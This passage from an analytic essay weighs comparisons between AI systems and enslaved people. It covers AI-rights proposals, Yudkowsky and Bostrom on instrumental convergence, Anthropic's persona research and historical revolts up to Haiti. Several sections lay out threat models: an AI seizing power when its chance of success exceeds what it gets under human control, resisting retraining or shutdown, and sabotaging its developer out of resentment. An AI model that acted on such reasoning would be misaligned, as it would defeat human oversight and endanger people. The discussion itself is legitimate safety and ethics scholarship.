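Salib and Goldstein's human examples mostly concern trade between groups that might otherwise fight, and they do not base their safety argument on slavery. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Salib and Goldstein also mention foreign companies and immigrants, who can usually enforce contracts in the United States even though they cannot vote in many elections.

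This is reasonable evidence that trade can reduce conflict between people. Other differences between the cities could partly explain the Indian result. The Israeli experiment avoids that problem by assigning people at random, but it measured votes and attitudes, not violence. In all these cases, each side could also keep producing things the other wanted.

One of their examples shows a further difficulty. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition pursued merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Salib and Goldstein cite this to show that contracts are worth little to people whom others may harm with impunity. But the merchants were very useful to Portugal, and their wealth attracted the inquisitors. Portugal lost trade while the Inquisition gained money. A model that treats "humans" or "AIs" as one player can't represent a small group that profits from an attack while its own side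 loses.

Salib and Goldstein make an economic case for the same rights in *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a post for Windfall Trust. They count AI labour as unfree labour, along with slavery, serfdom and the forced-labour systems of Spanish America. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else takes the proceeds, and they can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful. The post cites research finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by between 39% and 86%.

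These findings are about productivity, so they do not show that unfree workers revolt. They apply to AI only if a system has goals of its own that it would rather pursue. The post says that this is likely, and that today's systems already adjust their work to suit their own goals. It stresses that slavery was often extremely profitable for slaveholders, which helped it last despite its wider costs. AI companies would have a similar reason to oppose freeing their systems. The post suggests compensating the companies with a share of what the systems earn.

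Salib and Goldstein believe that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, and cite factory farming as evidence. They hope people will more readily accept rights for AIs that also benefit humans. *Consider granting AIs freedom* presents a less hopeful view of public opinion. It suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and gradually bringing them into the legal system, but acknowledges that doing this in response to signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

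### When people have nothing left to sell

Trade protects the weaker side only while that side has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think people may have something to offer for longer than many expect. People may remain better than AI at some physical tasks. Even if AI became better at everything, people could still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they would give up less than AI would by doing them.

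They illustrate this with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but the half-hour would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

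Whether people would be useful to an AI depends on what it is short of. If it lacked chips, people would be useful because they do not need chips to live. If it lacked energy, it would have to share that energy with people, who are less efficient workers. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They also argue that trade could become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, because the AI's time would be worth more. This is true if the AI improves only at its main work. But suppose Alice also learns to do her tax return in six minutes. Doing it herself now costs her $100 in time, so she will not pay Betty $300. Betty can lower her price, but at some point she could no longer afford food. Horses were in this position when engines could do their work for less than the cost of keeping a horse.

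*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished forum post that extends the model, suggests that some trade between humans and AI may not be enough for peace. With moderate economic ties, the AI helps to run supply chains and power grids. Its payoff is 3,500 from peace but 4,000 from attacking humans who leave it alone. Humans would prefer peace, but they expect the attack and so attack too. With deep ties, the AI relies on human workers to maintain and expand its data centres. Its payoff is then 4,000 from peace and only 3,000 from a one-sided attack, so peace becomes possible. These payoffs are also assumptions.

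If both sides could foresee when human labour would lose its value, the risk of conflict would rise long before then. In Salib and Goldstein's combined game, an attacker ends with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier profits, so it would compare the attack only with the trades still to come. If everyone knew that 1,666 trades remained, those trades would be worth 4,998, less than an attack. Each side would therefore want to attack just before that point, and then earlier still to act before the other, until neither had a reason to begin trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation needs a game with no fixed number of rounds. Uncertainty about when human labour will lose its value would therefore help to prevent conflict.

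They suggest that the law could stop AI from improving at certain jobs in which people still have an advantage, and that AI systems might pay to develop the human skills they need. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that his own proposal, unlike theirs, does not rely on AI systems wanting to employ people.

### Whether rights would speed the loss of human power

Owners of property can use it to buy weapons, influence and computing power. On the LessWrong page for *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. The co-author also cited "cost disease", the tendency of slow, labour-intensive work to take a larger share of spending as other goods become cheap. If this continued, the work that only people did could become a larger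 part of the economy, but this would not help people if AI could do that work too.

Salib and Goldstein give another reason why a stronger AI might still keep the peace. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from war and humans could expect 8%. A settlement would still be possible, but it would leave humans with between 8% and 28%.

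Windfall Trust accepts that AI systems might consume half of all resources, but argues that faster growth would eventually make up for it. For example, if an economy with AI rights grew by 5% a year and one without them by 3%, the first would be twice as large after about 36 years. Humans would then have as much from half of the first economy as from all of the second. But they would fall behind again if the AI share kept rising. The post proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes, which assumes that humans could still collect the tax from AI systems that owned much of the economy.

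Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make little difference to the risk of violence from AI systems that humans can easily control, or from those that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves. Rights would increase the danger only if a moderately powerful system used them to become overwhelmingly powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to improve or copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. The law could also forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, and require it to record how it uses computing power. Penalties would depend on how far an offence helped the system towards unchecked power, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, since losing that supply might hurt AI much more than people.

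They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, but this relies heavily on their claim that conflict is practically certain without rights. If conflict is certain, no reform can make it more likely. If the chance is only 10%, because owners usually find and correct dangerous goals, a law that made such correction harder could raise that chance.

They also seem to want rights that are both firm and easy to withdraw. They answer the worry that people could not take rights back by saying that people would unite to override those rights after a serious attack by AI. This may be true, but an AI system could reach the same conclusion. The easier it is for people to cancel its rights in an emergency, the less those rights reassure it that people will keep trading with it.

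### Wants that a maker chooses

AI developers choose the training that gives a system whatever goals it has. If they can make it want to serve, it may have no wish for freedom and no reason to revolt. Slaveholders did not decide what enslaved people would want. Even al-Salih, who could buy boys and train them for years, began with people who already had needs and loyalties.

Salib and Goldstein reply that developers can't yet do this reliably. Developers reward a system for behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. Another system learned to collect shields where monsters were common, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.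 Better training might solve this problem. That would greatly weaken the case for rights as a safety measure but not remove it, because rival groups could give their systems conflicting goals.

The moral question would remain even if training worked perfectly. In a Douglas Adams novel, a restaurant serves an animal that was bred to want to be eaten and offers itself to the diners. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. A machine designed to enjoy service raises the same disagreement. Unlike an enslaved person, it would not have lost an earlier life or earlier wishes, but its contentment would still be poor evidence that its owner was treating it fairly.

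A maker who could choose what an AI wanted could also control how it used its rights. A company might build an AI that wanted above all to give the company its wages. Contract and property rights would then do little for the AI, and the company could tell anyone the AI harmed to sue the AI instead of the company.

### Bryson and the word "slave"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson drew the opposite conclusion from the maker's power in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slave" she meant a servant that someone owns, not a person. People own robots and determine their goals, directly or by deciding how the robots learn. Bryson therefore argued that people should not build robots to which they would owe anything, and should not call robots persons. She thought that treating robots as persons would lead people to waste care and money on them and to blame them for what their makers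 had done.

Bryson later regretted using the word "slave", saying that people can't use it without calling up its human history, but she kept her argument. In a 2017 article with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, she accepted that the law could make AI systems legal persons but advised against it, partly because people could use such systems to escape liability. Salib and Goldstein believe that rights would improve accountability, because a system with its own property has something to lose. That works only if the system has enough property to pay for the harm it does and minds losing that property.

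Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject both robot rights and robot slaves in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They see robots as artefacts through which people act on one another. They argue that such things can't be granted or denied rights, and can't be dehumanised because they were never human. In their view, the debate takes attention away from biased systems, lost privacy and the exploited human labour on which AI depends, all of which harm the least privileged most.

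The comparison with enslaved people can be demeaning for a related reason. Slaveholders classed people with tools, as Aristotle did. Someone who calls a chatbot a slave may mean to raise its standing, but also implies that what slavery did to people could be done to a program that feels nothing. The descendants of enslaved people have good reason to object to this.

Dihal's defenders can reply that her comparison applies only to machines with minds. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because the comparison offended people. They can also say that concern for machines need not replace concern for people, since Dihal hopes stories of robot revolt will offer a new way to think about the enslavement of humans. These replies are fair, but they do not justify calling present systems slaves without evidence that those systems have interests.

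Salib and Goldstein avoid the insult in their safety article by leaving slavery out, although they make the comparison in their economic post. Applying the safety argument to enslaved people would be a bad mistake, because they had a right to freedom whether or not they could threaten anyone. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI rights because it may become dangerous, and they think overriding those rights for human safety has "lower moral stakes" than overriding a person's. Dihal's argument would likewise protect a harmless machine that could suffer. It doesn't support rights for a powerful machine that feels nothing, although Salib and Goldstein think rights could prevent a war in that case.

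## The view that non-human minds break the comparison

People who expect oppressed machines to revolt assume that a mind kept in service will come to resent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that assumption more than twenty years before he and Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thinks people resent exploitation because of how their ancestors evolved, and that a machine without those ancestors may not resent it. Expecting it to do so anyway is anthropomorphism, the mistake of assuming that a non-human thing has human motives or feelings.

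### A punch in the nose

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asks what would happen if someone walked up to an AI and punched it in the nose. A human would feel a rush of adrenaline and make fists before any conscious thought. A young AI would have no such reflex. It would notice only that something bad and unexpected had happened, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it understood people better, it would realise that the punch was deliberate and that the attacker could throw another. It could then try to block the next one or find out what the attacker wanted. Yudkowsky imagines it asking whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

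An AI that was hit would have no obvious reason to hit back. In itself, hitting back only injures a person, which the AI has no reason to want. The AI would first have to see that it and the attacker might be opponents, as in chess, where each player has reason to block whatever the other wants. It would also have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then, it might decide not to, because a crowd that would excuse a human for hitting back might want to destroy a machine that did.

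Yudkowsky argues that even if an AI worked out that retaliation is sometimes useful, it would treat retaliation as "just another subgoal" and have no use for an instinct to retaliate. Humans need the instinct because their neurons fire only about 200 times a second, which is too slow for reasoning in the middle of a fight. A processor that takes two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time with almost no delay. He says a reflex would make the AI perhaps 1% faster at most, and would also make it hit back when doing so damaged its own goals.

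The AI may not even take the attack personally. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone who hates technology removes some of the memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI would find that it had too little memory to predict traffic jams, but it would have no obvious reason to conclude that the person hated it rather than wanted more traffic jams. Yudkowsky says human goals centre on an "I" because natural selection worked mainly on individuals, and a designed mind need not have anything at that centre. He agrees that trying to keep a selfish mind enslaved would be "untenable", but thinks a machine that never had selfish goals would give its makers nothing to suppress.

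He then applies this to revolt. For millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates, so people evolved to resent exploitation and low rank and to overthrow the chief when they could. The word "rebellion" suggests "hidden, burning resentment", and he thinks it is silly to expect that from a machine. An AI might still try to exterminate humanity, but he guarantees that it would not make speeches about how humans have had their time. Radius, who leads the revolt in *R.U.R.*, is the kind of robot he has in mind.

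Yudkowsky shows that anyone who predicts a revolt by resentful machines has to explain where the resentment would come from. His reasoning does not guarantee that an AI would be free of resentment, because he was thinking of one that programmers would design piece by piece, and another way of building an AI might introduce it.

### Danger without a grievance

Yudkowsky did not conclude that AI would be safe. He wrote that Hollywood had trained people to worry about the wrong things, such as how to keep AIs enslaved, a worry held by people who think of them as enslaved humans. In a footnote, he imagines a traffic-control AI that starts running over pedestrians to speed up the cars, not out of hostility but because nothing in its design marks running them over as bad.

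The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated the general reason for concern in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. Survival is one such aim, because an agent that continues to exist can keep working on its goal.

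An AI could seek power or avoid destruction without lusting for power or fearing death. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot on its way to fetch coffee. The robot would try to avoid an oncoming truck if it were just smart enough to notice that it couldn't fetch the coffee after being run over. The online article *instrumental convergence* makes a similar point, that it would be silly to conclude that air passengers enjoy buying tickets just because they have all bought one.

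Setting the two arguments side by side shows where they separate.

| | Revolt from resentment | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People own the AI and make it work | The AI has a goal that takes time to achieve |
| Next step | The AI resents this treatment | Survival, resources and freedom from interference would help it succeed |
| Reason to act | It wants freedom or revenge | It is able enough to notice this and plan accordingly |
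| Result | It revolts when it can | It takes power when it can |

The comparison with slaves no longer applies at the second step, where resentment plays no part. An AI whose owners treated it very kindly could still have a reason to take power. Ownership still matters because, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, an owner who can switch the AI off or change its goals is an obstacle to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the comparison directly in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the supplement. They reject the claim that future AIs will be offended at having worked hard without pay and will take revenge on humanity, even though it would support their own conclusion that AI is likely to wipe people out. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness. They also reject the opposite mistake, which they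 call mechanomorphism, of expecting AI to behave like a stereotypical machine, for example by blindly carrying out its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. They argue that an AI that was good at predicting the world would know what people wanted, but they fear that it would not care.

Their main illustration is the chess computer Deep Blue. In 1996 it offered the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he had thought no computer would make. Deep Blue found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without any passion for chess. A human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue had never relied on that desire. Similarly, a machine could do what a rebel does without the motives that drive human rebels.

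Most writers on superintelligence already agreed on this before the book appeared. Eden (2016) reported in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all serious accounts of the subject explicitly rejected the robot uprising as anthropomorphic and attributed the danger to indifference. Critics who trace the fear of AI to slaveholders' fear of reprisals may therefore be right about robot-uprising films, but they have not explained why people believe a theory in which AI does not retaliate.

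The argument from instrumental convergence is itself weak on how much power an AI would seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money or other forms of power, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI would seek that kind of control, which doesn't follow from the fact that some power is useful for most goals. The human examples can't reassure anyone about AI, however, because evolved feelings help keep people from robbing banks. Yudkowsky's argument gives no more reason to expect those feelings in a machine than to expect resentment.

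A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an AI expects to achieve a share a of its goal if people stay in control, all of it if it gains complete power, and none of it if it tries and fails. If its chance of succeeding is s, it does better to try only when

s > a

An AI that expects to get 70% of what it wants under human control should leave people alone unless it has more than a 70% chance of seizing power. If it expects people to replace its goals, it expects to get almost nothing it wants under their control, so even a poor chance is worth taking. How people treat the AI therefore matters, because letting it achieve more of what it wants raises the chance of success it would need to justify the attempt. The calculation is crude because it leaves out smaller bids for power and any goal that counts harm to people as a loss.

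Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies the question in a formal model of decision-making. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim helps much in predicting what agents will do, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fleet of ships helps an agent conquer an island but not prove a theorem. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are those with s close to 1 in the calculation above.

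### Which way each difference cuts

Human subordinates and AI systems differ in many ways, and hardly any of the differences are purely reassuring or alarming. The first is the source of their motives. Slaveholders could make a fair guess at what enslaved people wanted because both were human. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their minds are similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI's mind might resemble neither. This removes a reason to expect an AI to feel rage at servitude, but also a reason to expect it to feel pity. Yudkowsky warned that a machine built to value only itself would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, because it would lack the other instincts that limit human selfishness.

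Developers who find a dangerous motive in an AI can also try to train it away, which no slaveholder could do. But an agent has a reason to resist changes to its preferences, and Bostrom considers this reason even more basic than survival for an artificial agent. *Instrumental Convergence*, also from the book's supplement, adds that an AI whose makers might rewrite it at any moment would urgently want to be somewhere else. The ability to edit preferences could also help to make peace. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Jefferson had no such way to learn what the people he enslaved would do if he freed them.

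A company can test one AI system and then run thousands of exact copies, whereas a master had to judge each servant separately. But if the tests miss a fault, every copy has it. Human rebels had to find and persuade one another, at the risk of meeting an informer. Copies that all wanted the same thing for the world would already agree on their aim, though if each cared chiefly about itself, they might fall out as al-Salih's regiments did. Bostrom thinks programs that could swap memories and skills might be less like a society of individuals than a "functional soup", which has no parallel in the history of servants.

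A machine's speed is mostly alarming. It does give the machine time to consider the consequences before it acts, so the machine is less likely than a person to lash out in anger. But people would have less time to notice what it was doing and intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would generally prefer a quick plan to a slow one, because less can go wrong with a quick plan.

Masters controlled people partly through hunger and pain, which also gave those people reasons to rebel. An AI has no body to starve or beat. Yudkowsky thinks it could do without pain, since a robot with a broken toe could reason that it should keep its weight off the toe. An AI would still need electricity and computer chips. People who control the supply have power over the AI, which gives it a reason to secure its own supply.

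Fear of death kept many people from rebelling against their masters. A program, however, may survive as a copy somewhere else, and Bostrom argues that it need not preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue its goal. It might therefore let people switch it off without resisting, but it might also risk one copy in an attempt that would terrify a human rebel.

Family ties both restrained enslaved people and drove them to resist, since owners could threaten to sell their children and parents ran away to prevent it. An AI has no children, so it lacks that grievance and people can't control it with that threat. Egypt's rulers wanted soldiers without relatives nearby and still lost power to them, because the soldiers formed ties with one another. Without family ties, humans also lose a protection. The elderly parents in Hanson's comparison with retired people are safe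 partly because their children love them.

### Keiper and Schulman's objections

In their 2011 New Atlantis essay *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman criticised Yudkowsky's dismissal of robot rebellion. They argue that if machines really have a nature different from ours, their psychology might be largely opaque to us. We would then have little hope of understanding them, let alone of guaranteeing that they were benevolent. This is a good objection to taking comfort in Yudkowsky's argument. A master who knew human nature could recognise a sullen servant, but nobody knows what the warning signs would be in a wholly different kind of mind.

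The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky himself, because Keiper and Schulman misdescribe his view. He wrote that designers would have to build benevolence into an AI, and that one without it might try to exterminate humanity. They describe him as expecting advanced machines to be so far above human thinking that they would have no interest in wiping people out.

Keiper and Schulman also draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs. On his account, an animal has goals because it must keep itself alive, and hunger and fear make some things worth pursuing and others worth avoiding. Keiper and Schulman infer that an AI without longings of its own could never understand human ones. Their example is a robot babysitter that must decide whether a very sad child may have some ice cream. They conclude that "a being lacking longings very similar to our own cannot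 be our friend".

If Jonas is right that purposes begin with bodily need, an AI has no purposes and so no reason to seek power, which would be more reassuring than Yudkowsky's view. But Deep Blue had no bodily needs and still beat Kasparov in their 1997 match, and today's AI agents complete long software tasks. These systems achieve results whether or not they have purposes in Jonas's sense. The claim about comprehension is also less plausible now, because current systems can explain fairly well why a sad child might want ice cream. Only the claim about friendship remains, and on that point Keiper and Schulman are close to Yudkowsky and Soares, who also expect a machine that understands people without caring about them.

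Keiper and Schulman also write that people want these machines "because we want both rulers and slaves". If so, the comparison with slavery could describe human wishes accurately even if it is wrong about how a machine would respond to them.

### What machines learn from human writing

Yudkowsky's young AI starts as a blank slate and has to work out from nothing why anyone would hit back. But developers train the language models behind today's AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people hitting back. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2001, when he noted in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature. He added that such an AI might just as easily overreact and start choking the person, or weep and complain that it was no longer loved.

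In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, develop this possibility into a general account of how AI assistants behave. They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next words of a text. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, the model has to keep track of what each of them believes and wants. It therefore learns to portray many characters. In the second stage, developers reward the answers they like, which selects and refines one character, the Assistant, with whom users then talk. Each rewarded answer is also evidence about what sort of character would give it.

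On this account, an AI can have human motives without having human ancestors. The model may portray the Assistant as believing that it deserves moral consideration. If the Assistant also believes that people have mistreated it, for instance by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may portray it as resentful. Marks and colleagues warn that an AI could then sabotage its developer in revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares reject almost exactly this scenario as anthropomorphic.

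Training the Assistant to say that it has no feelings or moral status might not help. It could lead the model to represent the Assistant as a character that believes otherwise and is lying, perhaps because someone has forced it to. When a servant in a novel insists on being perfectly happy, the novelist may well want readers to doubt it. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, and not using AI in ways that no plausible character would accept. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights is based instead on what an AI stands to gain or lose, and doesn't depend on resentment.

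In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that language models will resemble the people whose writing they learn from. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself, and her predictions would get worse if she did. People often predict another person's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, which works because human brains are alike. A language model starts out nothing like a human brain, so it would probably find another method. They say that if a company trained a model to speak nobly, the noble speech would still be a performance, and whatever produced it would not be very human at all.

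The example of the actress is a good answer to anyone who infers real anger from angry words, but it is less useful on the question of safety. If she plays a saboteur with real tools and follows the script, she does real damage whatever she feels. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Deep Blue supports this, since a machine that can play aggressively without feeling aggressive could presumably take revenge without feeling vengeful. They can reply that a performance may stop when circumstances change, and that whatever lies behind it will then matter more.

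Marks and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the model underneath the Assistant has goals of its own. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is more like a computer's operating system, and all the goals belong to the character it is running. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to show, for example to keep users engaged. If the operating-system view is correct, knowing how people behave in service is of some use in predicting how AI will behave. If the model is an alien agent, Bostrom's reasoning about unfamiliar goals is the better guide.

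Marks and colleagues give reasons to think that models will stay humanlike and reasons to think they may not. Training tends to reuse what a model already has, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms and wings, so a model that can already portray characters will probably keep doing so. But other networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level purely by trial and error, without human examples. So goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character, and much more of this training could weaken the likeness to humans. Marks and colleagues had not noticed it weakening during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

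The charge of anthropomorphism is harder to apply to models trained on human writing. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) separates the human qualities that observers attribute to a system from the human-like behaviour that a system produces because of its training data or design. Seeing resentment in a broken printer is an example of the first. Someone who expects resentment from a model trained on millions of accounts of resentful people can point to a possible cause, but may still be wrong. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people need concepts grounded in how AI systems are organised and what they have demonstrably done. By that standard, a claim that a model is resentful needs evidence from its behaviour as well as its training data.

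Human writing also contains several kinds of characters that a machine could imitate, including loyal servants and people who like their jobs as well as rebels, and many stories about robots. Marks and colleagues report that when they began an Anthropic model's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training had given the model this goal, and suspect that it took the idea from well-known stories of AI takeover. In *R.U.R.*, Čapek's robots say that they learned to dominate from human history books. A language model can learn the same lesson from the play, so repeatedly comparing AI to rebellious slaves could make the comparison slightly more accurate. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

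Such stories may matter most where AI differs most from people. Marks and colleagues note that fiction contains few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or altered, or who work with many copies of themselves. A model's portrayal of how the Assistant would feel about being shut down may therefore resemble people's attitudes toward death, even though its developers could restart it.

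## What happened when feared subordinates gained freedom or power

People who dismiss the fear of AI tend to assume that masters had little to fear from their subordinates, while those who defend it tend to assume the opposite. Historians have studied enough cases to test both assumptions. The cases here involve civilians (slaves, freed people and new voters) and exclude slave-soldiers.

Masters and rulers feared that the people below them would rise up and kill them and their families. They also had a separate fear of losing their position, which could mean paying for labour they had taken for free, sharing power with people they despised, or paying higher taxes. Frightened people often conflated the two, sometimes deliberately, because warning of a massacre wins more sympathy than complaining about wages. Only cases of slaughter could be precedents for AI killing everyone, while cases of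 lost position are closer to the worry that AI will take people's jobs and influence.

### A murder in Rome

In 61 CE a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect in charge of Rome. Tacitus gives two possible motives in *The Annals*. Either Pedanius had agreed to free the man for a price and then refused, or the two were rivals in love. Both motives suggest a personal dispute rather than a revolt, but custom required the execution of all 400 slaves in the household.

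Kajanto's *Tacitus on the Slaves* (1969) explains that when someone murdered a master, Roman law required the authorities to torture all the slaves who had been "under the same roof" and execute those who could have helped him but had not. In 57 CE the senate extended the penalty to slaves whom the victim had freed in his will. Kajanto thinks the practice was much older than the law. When a friend murdered the former consul Marcellus in 45 BCE, most of Marcellus's slaves fled, although everyone knew who the killer was. They presumably expected to die for failing to protect him.

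Some senators asked for mercy for Pedanius's slaves. The jurist Gaius Cassius answered that slaves were the dregs of every corner of the world and that masters could control them only by intimidation. He accepted that innocent people would die but said the public interest justified it. A crowd with stones and torches tried to stop the executions, so Nero lined the streets with troops while guards led the slaves, including women and children, to their deaths. But he vetoed a proposal to deport the freedmen who had lived in the house.

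The law gave each slave a strong reason to guard the master and inform on the others, and it may have kept some masters alive. But if few slaves killed their masters afterwards, that could mean that the law deterred them or that few had ever wanted to. Both Cassius and an opponent of the law could have cited so few killings in support of their views.

### Revolts on slave ships

The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarises a 2001 study by the economic historian David Richardson, who drew on data from more than 27,000 voyages in the Atlantic slave trade. For the period from about 1650 to 1860, he found 392 revolts on board and 93 attacks on ships or their boats by Africans on shore who seem to have been free.

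Dividing 392 by 27,000 gives a rate of about 1.5%. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives a similar figure, about 2% of voyages, as the most reliable estimate. But the records have gaps, and unrecorded revolts could make the true rate much higher. Richardson thinks as many as 10% of ships may have had a revolt in the eighteenth century, when nine-tenths of the known revolts took place.

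Crews had good reason to be afraid, but revolts rarely succeeded. Slavery and Remembrance describes a successful one in 1729, when the captives on the *Clare* drove off the crew and landed near Cape Coast Castle, in what is now Ghana.

The captives were unarmed and in chains, so the low rate of revolt does not mean that they were content. PsyPost also describes a collective action problem. All the captives would gain from a successful revolt, but whoever started one risked death for everyone else. Traders also doubled the size of their crews to prevent revolts, and Richardson estimates that this expense kept about a million more Africans from being shipped to America. Even failed revolts therefore had a large effect. The rate of 2% or 10% measures how often captives revolted despite the chains and the extra guards.

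### Haiti

The slaughter that slaveholders feared did happen in Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, after its slaves revolted in August 1791. Two months later a Paris newspaper reported 200 plantations on fire and 300 whites massacred, according to RACE.ED's *All the Devils Are Here*. The rebels forced France to abolish slavery in 1793. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who later led the country to independence, spent much of the next decade as a French general, defending abolition against other empires. The historian Julia Gaffield writes in *Jean-Jacques Dessalines* (2025) that people often forget this part of his life.

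Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to take back control of the colony, and it became clear that France was undoing abolition. Both sides then killed on a large scale. Dubois, in *Avengers of the New World*, reports that a French general found 800 corpses in one town while pursuing Dessalines's troops, and that a doctor they had taken prisoner said he had seen them kill white captives by the hundred. Their officers had been telling one another stories of the planters' cruelty, and Dubois thinks they probably also feared the return of slavery. But an elderly soldier named Pompée drew a gun to protect the doctor and said that anyone who wanted to kill him would have to kill Pompée first.

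During the Haitian War of Independence, the French hanged and drowned Black soldiers and farm workers in large numbers, burned some at the stake and set dogs on others. *French Atrocities during the Haitian War of Independence* (Girard, 2013) finds that the French expedition's leaders wrote of a war of "extermination" against the colony's adult Black population, but lost before they could carry it out. France had sent 44,000 to 48,000 men, and only 7,000 remained by the end of summer 1803, according to the online history Island Luminous.

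Dessalines declared independence on 1 January 1804, and over the next few months his soldiers killed most of the French colonists who had stayed. Estimates usually range from 3,000 to 7,000 deaths. Gaffield warns that the evidence is limited, the reported numbers conflict, and much of the news came from French and British writers who feared abolition. She disputes the common claim that every white person died. British and American merchants were safe, the new state welcomed Poles, and some French people became citizens. In an earlier article, Girard described the killings as a genocide that eradicated the white population, though his notes mention that the rebels spared a few priests and took in Polish deserters. The exceptions show that skin colour alone did not decide who died, but this was still a massacre, and its victims included planters' families.

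Historians also give different reasons for it. Girard lists revolutionary ideology, the habit of violence after thirteen years of war, revenge by former slaves on former masters, racism, and economic interest, since Black generals took over the plantations. Gaffield reports vengeance and protection against another invasion, which France was constantly threatening.

If the desire to avenge slavery was enough by itself to cause the killings, masters would be in danger whenever their slaves gained power. If the killings also required the threat of a return to slavery, then much of the danger came from the attempt to take freedom back. The order of events supports the second view. By 1801 Toussaint Louverture, himself a former slave, controlled the whole colony, and he encouraged white planters to come back and run their estates. Black leaders therefore already had the power to kill the colonists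 but did not use it in this way. The general killing came later, after Napoleon's invasion. This doesn't rule out revenge, because Dessalines was a different man from Louverture and had just fought a much crueller war.

The killings in Haiti show that masters' fears of slaughter sometimes had grounds. But they are weak evidence against freeing people, because France had freed the slaves eleven years earlier and had since tried to enslave them again.

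### Whether there was a plot in Charleston

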